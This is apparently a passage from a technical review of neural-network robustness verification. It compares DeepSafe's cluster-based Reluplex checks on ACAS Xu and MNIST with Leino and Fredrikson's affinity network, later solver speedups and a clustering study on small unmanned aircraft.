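Both versions of the preprint describe the results for only 36 of the 40 clusters. The version that Gopinath and colleagues published in 2018 seems to report a different run. According to Leino and Fredrikson, 16% of the cases in that version timed out after 12 hours, and the successful ones averaged 7.6 hours. In the preprint, 3 of 40 clusters (7.5%) timed out completely, and 12 of 40 (30%) had at least one timeout.

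Checking one target at a time produced at least one proof for 27 clusters, whereas only 18 had a proof of untargeted robustness. The nine extra clusters show that targeted queries can give a partial answer when the solver runs out of time. They don't show that the network is safe against one advisory and unsafe against another, because their remaining queries had no answer. The six clusters with counterexamples could include such cases, but the preprint doesn't break those clusters down by advisory.

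The 18 clusters are also weak evidence about the network as a whole. The 40 clusters are 0.6% of the total, and Gopinath and colleagues selected them because they expected the assumption about true labels to hold there.

### Expert review of the counterexamples

Gopinath and colleagues showed the counterexamples to the networks' developers, who gave a further criterion for validity. A valid counterexample should have the same intruder heading and two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly, and should differ from them only in the intruder's distance and direction.

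They added this test to the search by fixing the last three inputs and running Reluplex again on two slices of each of the six clusters. One slice fixes those inputs at their values at the cluster's centre, and the other at the combination of values that occurs most often in the cluster. The second slice has a smaller radius so that the search stays inside the cluster. At distance d from the centre, Pythagoras' theorem gives a radius of √(r² − d²), where r is the radius of the slice through the centre.

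In two of the six clusters, neither slice contained a counterexample. In the other four, Reluplex found counterexamples on at least one slice. The experts accepted these as valid but described them as small-range or border cases, not interesting or crucial ones. They called ACAS Xu a fairly robust system.

The two clusters without a counterexample on either slice have not been proved safe under the experts' test. Other inputs in these clusters may have different combinations of heading and speeds, and a valid counterexample could have one of those combinations.

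The slices can also include parts of a cluster that the original query left out. With r = 1 and d = 0.6, the original Manhattan ball lets distance and direction change by a total of 0.4 on the slice, while the new radius allows 0.8. Gopinath and colleagues ran the extra checks only where they already had a counterexample, so they did not search these parts of the 18 safe clusters.

The preprint illustrates four of the counterexamples. In three, the network confuses strong left with strong right, and in the fourth it advises strong right instead of clear of conflict. If the intruder is straight ahead, left and right turns may work equally well, and a small change in its position can reverse the preferred one. So the harm from a confusion depends on the encounter as well as on the two labels, which a single cost matrix for the whole input space can't represent. A designer choosing targets from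 the labels alone would probably first forbid confusing strong left with strong right, because a turn in the opposite direction sounds like the worst possible mistake.

Later work also found weaknesses in the turning advisories. *SafeDNN*, a talk by Pasareanu, one of DeepSafe's creators, describes an analysis that estimates how much of the input space leads to each outcome. The analysis found that an ACAS Xu network was highly robust when it advised clear of conflict, and more vulnerable when it advised weak left, strong left or strong right.

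### The same method on handwritten digits

On the 60,000 MNIST training images, DeepSafe produced 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 with a single image. The multi-image clusters averaged about 13 images, compared with 375 inputs for ACAS Xu. Here Gopinath and colleagues used the Manhattan distance for clustering as well, so the queries covered all of each shrunken region.

Reluplex checked the ten densest clusters, again with a limit of 12 hours for each. In eight, it found a counterexample for each of the nine other digits. In the two densest, it found counterexamples for every other digit except the one with the lowest score at the centre. Those two regions were safe against at most that one digit, and it is unclear from the preprint whether Reluplex proved them safe against it or ran out of time.

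Gopinath and colleagues checked the counterexamples by turning them into images. They show three images of a 1 that the network labels 8, 4 and 3. Although the counterexamples are solutions to margin queries, they rule out untargeted robustness in all ten regions, because each region contains an input for which the correct digit does not have the highest score.

### A network trained for a similar property

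Leino and Fredrikson present their affinity network for ACAS Xu as a much faster way to certify what DeepSafe certifies. It uses a Lipschitz bound to certify an input in a single pass, so a batch takes milliseconds. The network is larger than the one DeepSafe was tested on, with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each.

With ε = 0.010 in Euclidean distance, the network had a verified-robust accuracy of 74.9% and rejected 19.5% of inputs. The remaining 5.6% got a certificate for a set of advisories that didn't include the correct one. Accuracy without certification was 85.8%.

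To see how large these balls are, suppose the inputs are scaled as in the competition benchmark, where MathWorks divides the distance by 60,261, each angle by a full turn, and the aircraft's own speed by 1,100. A change of 0.010 is then about 600 feet of distance, 3.6° of angle, or 11 feet per second of speed, but not all three at once.

Leino and Fredrikson describe the property differently from the DeepSafe preprint. They call a region safe if the advisory changes by at most one step to the left or right, which they express with affinity sets of neighbouring advisories. In the preprint, a region is safe against a label chosen in the query. An affinity certificate rules out at least three of the five advisories at once, but DeepSafe can also rule out a single chosen advisory.

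The data also differ, because the ACAS Xu training data are not public. Leino and Fredrikson generated random inputs and labelled them with a public ACAS Xu network, so a "correct" advisory is one that agrees with that network. They estimated that the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels was about 0.02, and set ε to half of that. That distance depends on the sample. The input space is connected and the public network's label changes across boundaries within it, so a denser sample would contain closer pairs with different labels, and some balls of radius 0.010 must contain more than one advisory.

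They call their rejection rate of 19.5% comparable to DeepSafe's 16% of timeouts. The two percentages measure different things:

- A timeout means that nobody knows whether the property holds. It happens before the network is in use, and the network still gives an advisory for every input in that region. More computing time might settle the question.
- A rejection happens when the network is running. An aircraft that receives no advisory for one input in five needs another system to take over.

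The inputs also differed in difficulty. In their preprint, Gopinath and colleagues picked dense clusters, while Leino and Fredrikson tested random inputs from the full range.

The gain in speed comes mostly from training the network so that a simple Lipschitz bound is tight enough to be useful. An engineer who has to verify an existing network may find its bound too large to certify much, but can still use DeepSafe's queries, which don't require retraining.

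### How long ACAS Xu queries take now

Solvers have become much faster since 2017. Kaulen and colleagues report that the time limits for all the queries in one VNN-COMP benchmark can total at most six hours, half of what Gopinath and colleagues allowed for a single cluster. A benchmark with 100 queries can therefore allow at most 3.6 minutes per query on average, yet the best verifiers settle most of the competition's queries.

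Part of the improvement comes from dividing the input ranges, which works well when there are only five inputs. With the settings MathWorks gives, α,β-CROWN splits the inputs repeatedly and processes 1,000 parts at a time. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, extends this verifier to cut away parts of the input region already known to contain no counterexample. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the extension more than halved the running time on a different kind of problem, verifying neural networks that certify the stability of a control system.

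Dividing the proof instead of the inputs can also help. Pasareanu describes a property of ACAS Xu for which a single query timed out. The solver could prove the property in two steps, by showing that every input in the region produces a certain pattern of active neurons in one layer, and that this pattern always leads to the required output.

The times are not directly comparable because the competition's queries differ from DeepSafe's. The competition's queries cover boxes that engineers derived from requirements, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* works through all of them. One property requires the network to advise clear of conflict whenever the intruder is far enough away, which excludes the other four advisories throughout the region. Another covers encounters where the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and forbids only clear of conflict.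 Its query is satisfied only by an input where clear of conflict beats all four other advisories, so it checks targeted robustness exactly, without the stricter margin condition.

Requirements of this kind avoid DeepSafe's assumption about true labels, because the engineer states what the network must do in the region. But they leave out most of the input space, where nobody has written a simple rule. Clusters can supply regions there, provided someone checks that the labels are constant inside them.

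*Verification of DNN for sUAS CA* (Irfan, 2020) applied clustering on a larger scale, to networks for smaller unmanned aircraft. It replaced the balls with *hypercubes*, boxes with equal sides, and produced a median of 4,971 clusters and 70,834 hypercubes. If a hypercube failed the robustness check, the method split it and checked the parts, until each part was either robust or too small to split further. The method then gives the share of the total volume that is robust. This is more informative than DeepSafe's verdict on a whole region, because a single counterexample near the edge can change that verdict.

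The study then put the networks in a simulated control loop, where each advisory changes the positions of the aircraft and therefore the next inputs. Although the networks were not locally robust everywhere, an aircraft that followed their advisories avoided every collision under the study's assumptions about how the aircraft move.
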